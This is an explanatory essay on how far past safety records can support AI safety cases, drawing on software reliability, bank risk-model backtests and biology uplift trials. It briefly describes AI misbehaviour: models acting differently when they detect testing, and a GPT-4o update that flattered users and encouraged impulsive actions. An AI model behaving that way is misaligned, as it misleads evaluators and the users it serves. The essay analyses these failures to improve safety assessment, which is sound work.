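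Bishop and colleagues use the term "confidence horizon" for the amount of future use about which an assessor can be sufficiently confident. In one example, five vehicles work in a restricted place such as a mine for two years without a mishap. With a prior of 92%, an assessor who wants 95% confidence has a horizon five times as long as the record, or ten more years for those five vehicles. But if the manufacturer adds ten vehicles a month, the growing fleet will complete that amount of use in about ten months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below 15 months. In both cases, the horizon lengthens again as the vehicles continue to operate without a mishap.

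AI products can spread faster than mining trucks. If use doubles every six months, each half-year brings as much use as all the time before it. With the same prior, the horizon would stay at about 15 months no matter how long the clean record grew. An assessor with no prior view who used Littlewood and Strigini's formula would be 95% confident only about the next two weeks. A developer that wants a longer horizon has to slow the growth in use or find stronger evidence of another kind.

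In the simplest version of the method, one failure reduces the confidence to zero, because a system that has failed cannot be faultless. That is sensible for a new system but too harsh later, because even a system that meets a target of one failure in 100 million uses has about a 10% chance of failing in the first 10 million. The developer will usually try to repair the fault and start a new record. For machine-learning systems, Bishop and colleagues warn that repeated repairs may make the failure rate rise and fall without lasting improvement. After the incidents of 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could use the simplest version for cybersecurity evaluations.

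### When the conditions change

These calculations all assume a constant failure rate, which requires the same system and the same mix of uses. A summer of driving is poor evidence of how a car will perform in winter, and one test car cannot sample every region where the fleet will operate. Littlewood and Strigini note that an operating system's reliability can vary greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knows how to measure the difficulty of a software environment well enough to convert a failure rate from one environment to another.

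Changes to the system cause the same problem, even when developers intend them as improvements. A fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault might be than the one it fixed. To rule this out, engineers may have to run the changed software for a long time without a failure. AI developers update their models so often that they may never build up a long record for any one version.

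A developer can keep using the old record if it can show that the change did not make the system less safe. The old record can then err only by making the system look less safe than it is. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), several recent methods use a record in this way, and they can help when data from after the change are scarce.

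A record of safe operation in old conditions adds only modestly to confidence in new ones, even in a favourable case. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a self-driving vehicle that moves to slightly easier conditions, where 9% of situations are adverse instead of 14%. After 200 clean scenarios in the new conditions, the assessor has 84.4% confidence in the vehicle without the old record. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raises this to about 89.9%, and further ones add almost nothing. The most that old scenarios can add depends on what the assessor initially believed, including how likely the new conditions were to be no worse than the old.

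The company with the chat assistant cannot use its old record this way. It is giving the model tools and removing the person who reads each answer, so it has good reason to think the new conditions are more dangerous.

### Ariane 5

The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, showed how little an old record can mean after such a change. The rocket veered off course about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, broke up and exploded, according to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) reports that the flight was normal until both inertial reference systems, which track a rocket's position and motion, failed at the same time.

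Those units ran software from Ariane 4. One function aligned them before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, as Ariane 4's requirements specified. It served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. The function calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed, and the software converted this into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value had stayed small enough on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 followed a different early path and gained horizontal speed much faster, so the value became too large to convert. The unit treated this as an error and shut down. Its identical backup failed within about one data cycle, according to BTW Media.

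More successful flights of Ariane 4 would not have helped, because none of them would have produced such a large value. Bishop and colleagues put the chance that the original control system would destroy an Ariane 5 at 100%. The limit in the earlier example allowed for a failure in every session of a new kind. Ariane 5 shows that this can happen, even though allowing for it may look absurdly cautious.

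A mechanistic argument could have revealed the fault if an engineer had calculated the horizontal speed on the new path, traced it through the software, and found that the value was too large to convert. But a proof that the software met its specification might have missed the problem because, as BTW Media reports, the specification left out the Ariane 5 trajectory. A stress test could also have revealed the fault if engineers had run the real units on a simulated Ariane 5 flight. Engineers did test the whole control system, but they used simulated outputs in place of the real units, so the faulty conversion never took place.

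### Nimrod

The Nimrod had a much more relevant record. On 2 September 2006, one of these Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review published in 2009, told the Piper 25 Oil & Gas UK Conference that the fire followed air-to-air refuelling. Leaking fuel had met an exposed hot pipe, and the deeper causes included design flaws from 30 years earlier (Haddon-Cave, 2017).

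The Nimrod aircraft had a safety case that missed the main dangers. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the Nimrod review's finding that the document took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000. The work suffered because many people assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. People who believed this had little reason to search hard for faults, so the flying record weakened the search that might have corrected their belief.

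By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 30 clean years would support only even odds of another 30 if nothing else were known. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* traces the accident to three sets of design flaws, which dated from 1969, 1979 and 1989. No aircraft flew with all three before 1989, so the relevant record was only about 16 years long when the safety case was finished.

A mechanistic argument had the best chance of preventing the accident. Engineers could have traced where fuel might leak, where it would run and what it could touch. They could then have seen that fuel must not reach a hot pipe, without knowing how often it did. A stress test would have been less useful, because only someone who already suspected the danger would have thought to stage a leak beside that pipe.

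Better use of the past record might also have been enough to reveal the danger. Risktec notes several earlier incidents and warning signs that might have alerted people to it. The 30 years look free of failures only if the loss of an aircraft is the only event counted. An assessor who had also counted the earlier incidents would have had a reason to look for their cause.

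## What finance learned from risk models that passed their backtests

A bank can compare its forecasts of rare losses with its actual profit or loss each trading day, about 250 times a year. Regulators have required banks to run backtests, which check a forecasting model against past data, since the late 1990s. Several large banks passed for years and then suffered losses in 2007 and 2008 far larger than their models had predicted. Banks and regulators recorded these failures day by day, in enough detail to separate several causes.

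### Value-at-Risk

Value-at-Risk, or VaR, is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a stated small share of days, such as 1%. The Swiss bank UBS calculated it by historical simulation. The bank worked out how each day's market movements from the previous five years would affect its current positions.

Suppose a bank does this with 1,000 past days and finds that its present positions would have lost more than $20 million on ten of them. Ten days are 1% of 1,000, so the bank's one-day VaR is $20 million. The chance of a larger loss tomorrow is 1% if tomorrow's markets behave like a day drawn at random from those 1,000, and that assumption is an inductive warrant.

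To backtest the model, the bank compares each evening's VaR with the next day's result. A day when the loss exceeds VaR is an exception. Over 250 trading days, an accurate model should have two or three exceptions.

VaR does not measure how large the losses beyond it might be. With a VaR of $20 million, a loss of $21 million and a loss of $2 billion each count as one exception.

### The traffic-light rule

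The Basel Committee, a group of banking regulators, sets international standards for capital, the money a bank must have available to absorb losses. In 1996 it began to let banks base part of this requirement on their own VaR models. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) sorts the models into three zones by their number of exceptions in 250 days. It also gives the chances of various outcomes for accurate and inaccurate models:

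| True exception rate | Green (0 to 4) | Yellow (5 to 9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The second row shows the rule's main weakness. If losses exceed VaR on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, the chance of at most four exceptions is

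$$\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{250}{k}(0.02)^k(0.98)^{250-k}\approx 44\%$$

A stricter limit would not have solved the problem. If the green zone had ended at two exceptions, only 12% of these models would have passed, but 46% of accurate models would have failed.

More data would help. With 1,000 days, the same method of drawing the zones would put up to 14 exceptions in the green zone, and a model with a 2% exception rate would land there only about 10% of the time. But 1,000 trading days are four years, and the oldest data may be less relevant because it comes from a very different market.

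The calculation also assumes that an exception on one day does not make one more likely the next day. But the Committee warned that in a "regime shift" many prices might start to move differently at once, and that a model could then have ten exceptions for a single reason. It also wrote that no VaR model would be immune to such changes, because all of them rely on past market behavior.

Regulators never fully trusted a good backtest. Under the 1996 rule, even a bank in the green zone needed capital of at least three times its VaR, and a bank in the red zone needed four times. A bank in the yellow zone had to prove that its model was sound, much as a developer bears the burden of proof in a safety case. The current Basel Framework, published by the Bank for International Settlements, has the same three zones, with multipliers from 1.5 to 2.

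The multiplier was needed partly because the capital rule used losses over ten days, while the Committee backtested one-day forecasts, from which banks had to extrapolate. The Committee chose one day because banks change their positions so much in ten days that a backtest over that period would mean little.

### Six banks in 1998

In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt, and markets around the world became much more volatile. *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) compared the VaR forecasts of six large American banks with their daily results, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000.

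Over the whole period, the banks' models looked too cautious. At a rate of 1%, the six banks should have had about 36 exceptions between them, and they had 16. But 14 of the 16 fell between August and October 1998. The exception rate was 3.6% in those three months and about 0.06% in the rest of the period.

No bank had more than six exceptions in the whole period, so none could have reached the red zone. One bank had only three exceptions, but on its worst day it lost more than 11 times its average VaR for those months.

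Berkowitz and O'Brien built a much simpler model that used only each bank's past profits and losses, not its holdings, and adjusted quickly when those profits and losses began to swing more widely. The banks' own models covered tens of thousands of positions and several thousand prices, yet they forecast no better. During the crisis, the simple model's VaR rose by between 80% and 250% for four of the five banks that had exceptions. The banks' figures ranged from 20% lower to 30% higher than in the three months before.

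The banks knew in detail how price changes would affect their positions, but their estimates of how much prices would change were out of date. A safety case could fail in the same way if it combines a detailed mechanism with an old estimate of how people use an AI model. But a bank could not use the simple risk model to identify which of its positions were dangerous.

### The losses of 2007 and 2008

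*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) studied five large American banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. Before June 2007, the banks had almost no exceptions, and their average VaRs were roughly twice what accurate ones would have been. After that, all five had too many exceptions, often in clusters.

For four of the five banks, the exception rate over the whole period was not significantly different from 1%. A supervisor who looked only at the total would have found nothing wrong, although the models had overstated risk before the crisis and understated it during the crisis.

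UBS had an even cleaner record before the crisis. According to *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, a report on the trade website Risk.net, the bank's 16 exceptions in the third quarter of 2007 were its first since 1998. UBS counted 29 exceptions in all of 2007 and 50 in 2008, when they occurred on about one trading day in five.

The 2008 figure would probably have been worse if UBS had not taken some of its most troubled positions out of the calculation. From January 2008 its VaR excluded hard-to-sell investments tied to American home mortgages, and in the second quarter it also removed securities backed by student loans. The exclusions were defensible because VaR works poorly for assets that nobody is trading, and UBS limited the size of the mortgage positions directly instead. But its average one-day VaR fell from 159 million Swiss francs in 2007 to 133 million in 2008, so the bank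 looked safer by that measure even though the number of exceptions rose by more than 70%.

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) puts UBS's write-downs for 2007 and the first half of 2008 at about $42.8 billion. About half came from "super senior" securities, the parts of bundled mortgage debt that would be the last to bear losses. They had the highest possible credit rating. UBS held $50 billion of them just before the crisis and considered them almost risk-free.

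An earlier crisis had helped lead UBS into this one. After heavy losses on Swiss commercial mortgages in the 1990s, the bank preferred securities it could easily sell to loans it could not. The mortgage securities seemed easy to sell until buyers disappeared.

The Commission found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks to earn bonuses. They had trusted the bank's risk controls and were still adding super senior securities in the second quarter of 2007. As with the Nimrod aircraft, confidence based on past success made people less likely to look for the fault.

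### Moves of 25 standard deviations

In August 2007, David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, attributed a 27% loss in one of the bank's hedge funds since the start of the year to "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Here, a standard deviation measures the typical size of a fluctuation in daily results.

One commentator wrote that such a day should come once in 100,000 years. *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculates the odds assuming that losses follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The table compares some of its results with those for a standard fat-tailed curve, on which extreme days are more common. That curve is Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom, scaled to have the same standard deviation.

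| Loss, in standard deviations | Normal curve | Fat-tailed curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Once in 3 years | Once in 7 months |
| 5 | Once in 14,000 years | Once in 2.5 years |
| 10 | Once in about $5 \times 10^{20}$ years | Once in 19 years |
| 25 | Once in about $10^{135}$ years | Once in 300 years |

Dowd and colleagues suggest that a bank with such losses is either incredibly unlucky or incompetent. They dismiss fat tails as irrelevant because a probability of one in $10^{135}$ could be wrong by a hundred decimal places and still be extremely small. Their argument holds only if the tails are just slightly fat. On the curve in the table, a 25-standard-deviation loss is rare but believable. Several in a row would still be very unlikely if the days were independent, but days with large market moves tend to cluster, as they did in 1998.

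In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), the former trader Nassim Taleb discusses a similar excuse. After the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998, at least two of its partners called the collapse a 10-standard-deviation event. Taleb compares this to measuring a table with a ruler and getting an absurd result, which probably means the ruler is wrong.

Bayes' rule shows how strong this reply is. A loss of 10 standard deviations has a chance of about $7.6 \times 10^{-24}$ per day on the normal curve and about $2.1 \times 10^{-4}$ on the fat-tailed one. Suppose that someone begins with odds of a million to one in favour of the normal curve. After a single such day, the odds in favour of the fat-tailed curve are

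$$\frac{1}{10^{6}} \times \frac{2.1 \times 10^{-4}}{7.6 \times 10^{-24}} \approx 3 \times 10^{13}$$

After one day of extreme losses, even someone who was almost sure that returns follow a normal curve has good reason to be almost sure they don't. Likewise, if a safety case puts the chance of a disaster at one in ten million per year and the disaster happens in the first year, a mistake in the case is a much better explanation than bad luck.

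### Why past losses were a poor guide

The most obvious cause is that the sample came from a calm period. If daily results follow a normal curve and their standard deviation triples, losses will exceed the old 1% limit on about 22% of days, close to UBS's rate in 2008. The bank's five-year window also made its VaR slow to react. In a window of 1,250 days, VaR is about the 13th-worst loss, so about a dozen losses must exceed the worst loss of the old period before VaR does.

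Assuming thin tails is a different mistake, which leads a bank to underestimate its very worst days. A calm sample alone can't explain Viniar's remark, because even if the true standard deviation had tripled, his 25-standard-deviation moves would still have been moves of more than eight standard deviations. On a normal curve, Dowd and colleagues would expect a move that large less than once in the history of the universe. But thin tails can't explain most of UBS's 50 exceptions in a year, because UBS used historical simulation, which relies on real past losses instead of a bell curve.

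Another cause was that banks had changed what they owned. VaR allows for this in principle, because it applies past market movements to present positions. But a new kind of security has no history of bad times, so the bank has to use the history of something similar. UBS had assumed that the prices of some investments and the contracts meant to offset them moved together. It named the breakdown of such relationships and the extreme market movements as main causes of its exceptions.

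When a risk model fails a backtest, the cause may be that the bank changed its positions during the day. To check this, the Basel Committee recommended that banks calculate, besides their actual result, what they would have earned if they had left the previous evening's positions untouched. If the model also fails against that figure, trading during the day is not the cause. OpenAI ran a similar check on Deployment Simulation, itself a kind of backtest, by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations.

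Banks can also change the market by responding to it. When prices swing more widely, VaR rises, and banks that have reached their limits must sell. If many use similar models, they sell at the same time, which pushes prices down and raises VaR again. Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, uses the term "endogenous risk" for danger that market participants create in this way. Data from a time when few banks followed VaR limits would not reflect this risk.

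The economist Robert Lucas made a more general version of this argument in 1976, now called the Lucas critique. A pattern in past behaviour may disappear once a government bases a policy on it, because people adjust to the policy. For example, if lenders approve everyone with a credit score above a certain level, borrowers will find ways to reach that level without becoming more reliable, and the score will become less predictive.

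The evidence that VaR itself drove the crisis is mixed. If VaR limits had forced banks to sell together, their VaRs should have jumped together as markets moved. O'Brien and Szerszen found that the banks' VaRs were much more closely correlated during the crisis than before it, but they attribute this mainly to how slowly all of them rose. The slow rise fits VaRs estimated on data from a calm period better than it fits a rush of forced sales, though banks may still have been forced to sell for other reasons, such as lenders demanding their money back.

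### Good records produced by chance

A past record can also mislead when the market has not changed. If an investor tests many strategies on the same data and keeps the best, that strategy may only have been lucky. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) calculates how quickly this happens.

They measure success by the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of those returns and expressed per year. Suppose that a strategy has no merit, so its true ratio is zero. Over $y$ years of data, its measured ratio will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{y}$. If a researcher tries $N$ independent strategies of this kind, the best of them should have a measured ratio of about

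$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{y}}\left((1-\gamma)\,Z^{-1}\!\left[1-\frac{1}{N}\right]+\gamma\,Z^{-1}\!\left[1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right]\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is about 0.577, $e$ is about 2.718, and $Z^{-1}[x]$ is the value that a standard normal draw falls below with probability $x$. With $N = 45$, the expression in the large brackets is about 2.24, or the square root of five. On five years of data, the best of 45 worthless strategies should therefore appear to have a Sharpe ratio of 1, which many investors would find attractive.

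The formula also gives the amount of data needed to keep the expected ratio of the best worthless strategy down to 1:

| Independent strategies tried | Years of data needed |
|---|---|
| 7 | 2 |
| 45 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 24 |

A computer can try a million strategies in far less time than it takes to collect 24 years of data. Many would be close variants of one another, so there would be fewer independent trials, but an outsider usually cannot tell how many fewer. Bailey and colleagues complain that analysts rarely report how many strategies they tried, which readers need to know to judge a backtest.

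The usual precaution is to set some data aside and test the finished strategy on them. This fails if the researcher then changes the strategy and tests again, because the reserved data become part of the search. Bailey and colleagues praise two researchers who announced a strategy at a conference and promised to publish its results on the following six months of data, which did not yet exist and so could not have been used to tune it. OpenAI's team took a similar precaution when it registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 before release.

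AI developers face the same problem when they reuse a safety test. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model and tests each on the same 100 scenarios, and every version would misbehave in 5% of situations like those in the test. Each version has a 4% chance of failing at most one scenario, but there is a 53% chance that at least one of the 20 will do so. If the developer releases that version and reports its score, it will claim a failure rate of 1% or less when the true rate is 5%.

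A larger test reduces this kind of luck. With 10,000 scenarios, the best of the 20 versions would probably score between 4% and 5%. But a larger test doesn't help if the developer studies each failure and trains the model until it passes that scenario, because the score then improves whether or not the model behaves better elsewhere. Anthropic tried to avoid this with Mythos Preview by making its corrective training tasks different from its alignment tests. A developer can also keep a set of scenarios that it uses only once, or have outsiders write new ones for each release. Either way, the safety case should state how many versions the developer tested and how often it changed the model in response to the results.

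### Stress tests and better measures

Banks and regulators have tried several ways to correct VaR's faults. One of them, stressed VaR, applies the market movements of a past crisis to the bank's current positions, so a calm recent period can no longer make the risk look low. It still assumes that the next crisis will resemble an earlier one.

Expected shortfall, the average loss on days when losses exceed VaR, is meant to measure the size of extreme losses. If two portfolios both have a VaR of $20 million, but one loses an average of $25 million on its worst days and the other $200 million, expected shortfall will show the difference. However, the worst 1% of days amounts to only two or three days a year, so the average is based on very little data. When O'Brien and Szerszen estimated expected shortfall from the five banks' results, their figures were reasonably close before the crisis but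 too low during it.

In a stress test, a bank chooses a severe scenario, such as a 30% fall in house prices, and calculates what it would lose, regardless of how often such a fall has happened. This works only if the scenario is at least as severe as what later happens, and the same is true of stress tests of AI models. UBS had stress tests before the crisis, but the Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that their scenarios were "far too optimistic". It added that virtually all other market participants had misjudged the same risks, and that supervisors had also failed to see the danger in time.

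Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that financed much of the American mortgage market, also passed a stress test. Their regulator ran it from 2002 and rated both companies adequately capitalized until shortly before the government took them over in September 2008. In 2015 the economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen traced the test's failure to two faults. The regulator had never updated the test's model of how often borrowers default, although mortgage lending had changed greatly, and its scenario for house prices was too mild. A harsher scenario alone would not have been enough, because the model would still have underestimated how many of the new borrowers would default.

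In a safety case, the outdated part might be the model that simulates the user or the one that grades the answers. A developer could make its test scenarios harder every year and still miss new kinds of misbehaviour if the grader did not detect them.

Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, shows that a severe scenario can also test for the wrong danger. The bank had invested customers' deposits in long-term bonds when interest rates were low. As rates rose, the bonds lost value, and worried customers withdrew $42 billion in one day. The bank was not yet subject to the Federal Reserve's stress tests, but the main scenarios in 2022 and 2023 would have tested this weakness poorly because they assumed a deep recession in which interest rates fell, which would have raised the value of the bank's bonds.

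A scenario that is severe for most banks can therefore be mild for one with an unusual weakness. Lynch and colleagues found the same with AI models in their simulated workplaces.

One partial remedy is a reverse stress test, in which staff assume that the bank has collapsed and look for events that could have caused it, rather than choosing a scenario and checking whether the bank would survive. At Silicon Valley Bank, this might have led staff to ask how far rates would have to rise before losses on the bonds used up the bank's capital. An AI developer could assume that its agent has emptied a customer's bank account, and work backwards to the permissions, instructions and missing checks that allowed it. The method helps people find dangers specific to their own system, but they still have to think of the route to failure.

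### Where banks and AI developers differ

A bank can check its forecast every day against the money it made or lost, although Berkowitz and O'Brien note that banks still have some discretion over when to record gains or losses on assets that rarely trade. An AI developer, by contrast, has to decide what counts as misbehaviour and then find it among millions of conversations, usually with the help of another model.

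Banks also have decades of market data, including several crises, whereas frontier models have existed for only a few years and each generation differs from the last. The AI failures that matter most are much rarer than the losses counted in a VaR backtest, which are expected on 1% of days. By the rule of three, 250 days without a failure show only that the daily failure rate is below about 1.2%, with 95% confidence. That is close to the 1% rate tested in a VaR backtest, but it can't show that a system meets a limit of one in ten million per year.

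An AI model can behave differently when it detects that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). A portfolio can't, but the people who run it can respond to a backtest, for example by moving positions into a category that the test leaves out. Regulators can forbid this or check the accounts for it. An AI developer has no comparable record of what its model detected and can only infer this from the model's reasoning and internal activity.

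AI developers have one advantage over banks because they can study causes directly. A developer can give a model the same task a thousand times, change one sentence and compare the results. Economists have to infer causes from a few crises, since a bank can't rerun September 2008 with different positions to see how other traders would have reacted.

Copies of one AI model are more alike than any two banks. Berkowitz and O'Brien studied six banks whose daily results were only weakly correlated, even in the autumn of 1998, partly because the banks owned different assets. If 10,000 firms use the same model as an agent, one unusual input, such as a misleading notice in a popular software package, could cause all the copies to fail on the same day.

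Banks also hold capital to absorb losses when the model is wrong. Regulators set it at several times VaR because they expected errors that no backtest would reveal. Money can't undo a disaster that kills thousands of people, so an AI developer needs another safeguard against error. For example, it can limit an agent's permissions so that the agent could not cause such a disaster even if the argument for its good behaviour were false.

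## Whether results from tested users hold for new users

The banks' risk models went wrong partly because the banks had changed what they owned. An AI developer can face the same problem when its customers change. The company with the chat assistant has a year of evidence about people who wanted a chat assistant, but its new agent will attract firms that want to hand over whole jobs, and perhaps a few people who want to use an unsupervised agent to do harm.

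### Reweighting the results

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, use the term "transportability" for the question of when a result from one population applies to another. In their main example, researchers run a randomized trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the same treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can take the result for each age group in Los Angeles and weight it by that group's share of New York's population:

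$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

Here $x$ is the treatment, $y$ the outcome and $z$ the age group. The term $do(x)$ means researchers assign the treatment instead of letting people choose it, and the asterisk marks the new population.

A developer could use the same formula, replacing age with skill. The table gives invented numbers for a study of how often people complete a dangerous task with and without a model's help.

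| Group | Success without the model | Success with it | Share of the study | Share of real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1% | 2% | 90% | 60% |
| Skilled people | 10% | 20% | 10% | 40% |

The model raises the overall success rate from 1.9% to 3.8% in the study, and would raise it from 4.6% to 9.2% among real users. The rate doubles in both populations, but it rises by 4.6 percentage points among real users and 1.9 in the study, because more of the real users are skilled. A developer that applied the study's average rise to real users would miss more than half of the extra successes.

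Now suppose that 10% of the real users are experts and that the study included none. Novices then make up 54% of users and skilled people 36%, and together they account for a rise of about 4.1 points. The experts could add nothing, if they would all succeed without the model, or as much as 10 points, if they would all fail without it and succeed with it. Even if the model never makes anyone worse, the total rise could therefore be anywhere from about 4.1 to 14.1 points. A larger study of novices and skilled people would not narrow that range, because it still would not measure the model's effect on experts.

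Reweighting can go wrong even when the study includes every group. Pearl and Bareinboim change their example so that the researchers know people's language skills but not their ages. Age still determines how people respond to the treatment, and language skill is only correlated with age. If New Yorkers acquire these skills younger, a New Yorker with a given level of skill is probably younger than someone in Los Angeles with the same level, and may respond differently. The researchers cannot tell from the data on skills and outcomes whether reweighting is right, because that depends on why the two cities differ. A developer that groups users by their biology degrees could make the same mistake if users' results depend on how well they question a model.

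Researchers also have to measure skill before people start using the model. If people learn from using the model, their later skill is partly an effect of the model, and the formula above no longer holds.

In a safety case, the warrant is the assumption that tested and new users with the same skill respond alike. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers seldom write such assumptions down and instead "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because stating an assumption invites criticism.

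### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, AI models were beating experts on written biology tests, but it was unclear whether they could help a beginner do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a Massachusetts laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet.

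The participants worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff gave them goals but no instructions. The people who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed them. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, that interval corresponds to a rate with AI between 1.6% and 17%. The trial therefore found no benefit from AI on this outcome but could not exclude a large one.

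Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They estimate that, because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Most of the other results leaned towards a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. After seeing the low completion rates, the team also pooled all the tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

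Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. The trial also did not test models with extra tools built around them.

### Experts, teams and longer projects

The trial has no figure for experts. The team checked whether earlier experience with biology changed the effect of AI on participants' success at growing cells, and found no sign that it did. But 84% of the participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point survey of experience, so the check mostly compared beginners with one another.

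Hong and colleagues suggest that trained people may get more from a model because they notice wrong answers and know what to ask next. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, adds that experts in adjacent fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. When Anthropic had specialists test Claude Mythos Preview, several concluded that it helped users most in the areas they knew least about, although one cautioned that people may not notice errors outside their own field. These views are compatible if the people who gain most are experts in one part of a project and beginners in another, a combination that is rare in a trial of undergraduates.

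The trial's participants worked alone, and teams could do much better. If each person has an independent 40% chance of mastering each of three tasks, one person masters all three 6.4% of the time, close to what the trial found. A team of four, which needs only one capable member for each task, would succeed about 66% of the time. The gain would be smaller in practice, because people who are good at one laboratory task tend to be good at others.

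A determined attacker could also spend more time than the tested users did. The sessions added up to 156 hours, and the AI group was further along at nearly every step. Some people in that group might have finished if they had been given another few months.

### Later models and more skilled participants

Whether the result holds for later models depends on why the novices failed. If they lacked manual skill, a better adviser might not help much. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations for the cloning task, which involves assembling DNA. The original analysis implied that 56 people in the AI group had made the right choices on the computer and that only 12 of them (21%) then succeeded at the bench. By the new count, only 29 had made workable choices, so up to 41% of them succeeded.

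Many of the others had followed bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, so a new trial could find a larger benefit. Their work weakens any safety case that cites the 2025 trial as evidence that the need for hands-on skill will keep novices from succeeding. However, nobody can know how many of those who followed bad advice would still have failed for another reason if they had been given better advice.

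Other trials changed the participants or the task:

- In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on computer-based problems, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The participants were ten people from fields such as English and philosophy and 47 with a scientific or technical background who could program. Some had experience in testing language models, so "novice" did not mean quite what it meant in the laboratory trial.
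- Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had people with a little relevant education write attack plans with a pre-release model or with public tools. They deliberately left out people with no training and people with more. They confirmed a material benefit for radiological attacks only, and not for chemical, biological or nuclear ones.
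- Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training to write a protocol for recovering a virus. The 12 who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures out of a possible 18, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used Claude Opus 4.6. Any one such failure would ruin the procedure, and nobody wrote a complete protocol.

The trial with biologists is the closest to the missing case, since it combines skilled people with a stronger model. But the groups were small, and the participants only wrote protocols. An earlier group using the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group, but it had four days instead of three. By June, Anthropic thought that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Few volunteers in a novice trial would be such actors.

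Trials also take so long that the tested models are out of date by the end. In a post published by METR (2026), a member of the team behind the laboratory trial says that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The author proposes large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests in between, but accepts that this makes sense only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. Trials of expert teams inventing new weapons would be even harder to run, because such teams are hard to recruit and success at novel research is hard to define.

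### The GPT-4o update

Even a test on real customers can give misleading results. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later. The update flattered people and, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains, also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests had generally looked good. In a small A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users who have the old one, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests checked for flattery. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong decision.

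Including more users in the A/B test would not have fixed one of its weaknesses. The test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training reward based on the same kind of rating. If people give a thumbs-up to answers that flatter them, training on those ratings produces more flattery, which then raises the model's score in a test that counts the ratings.

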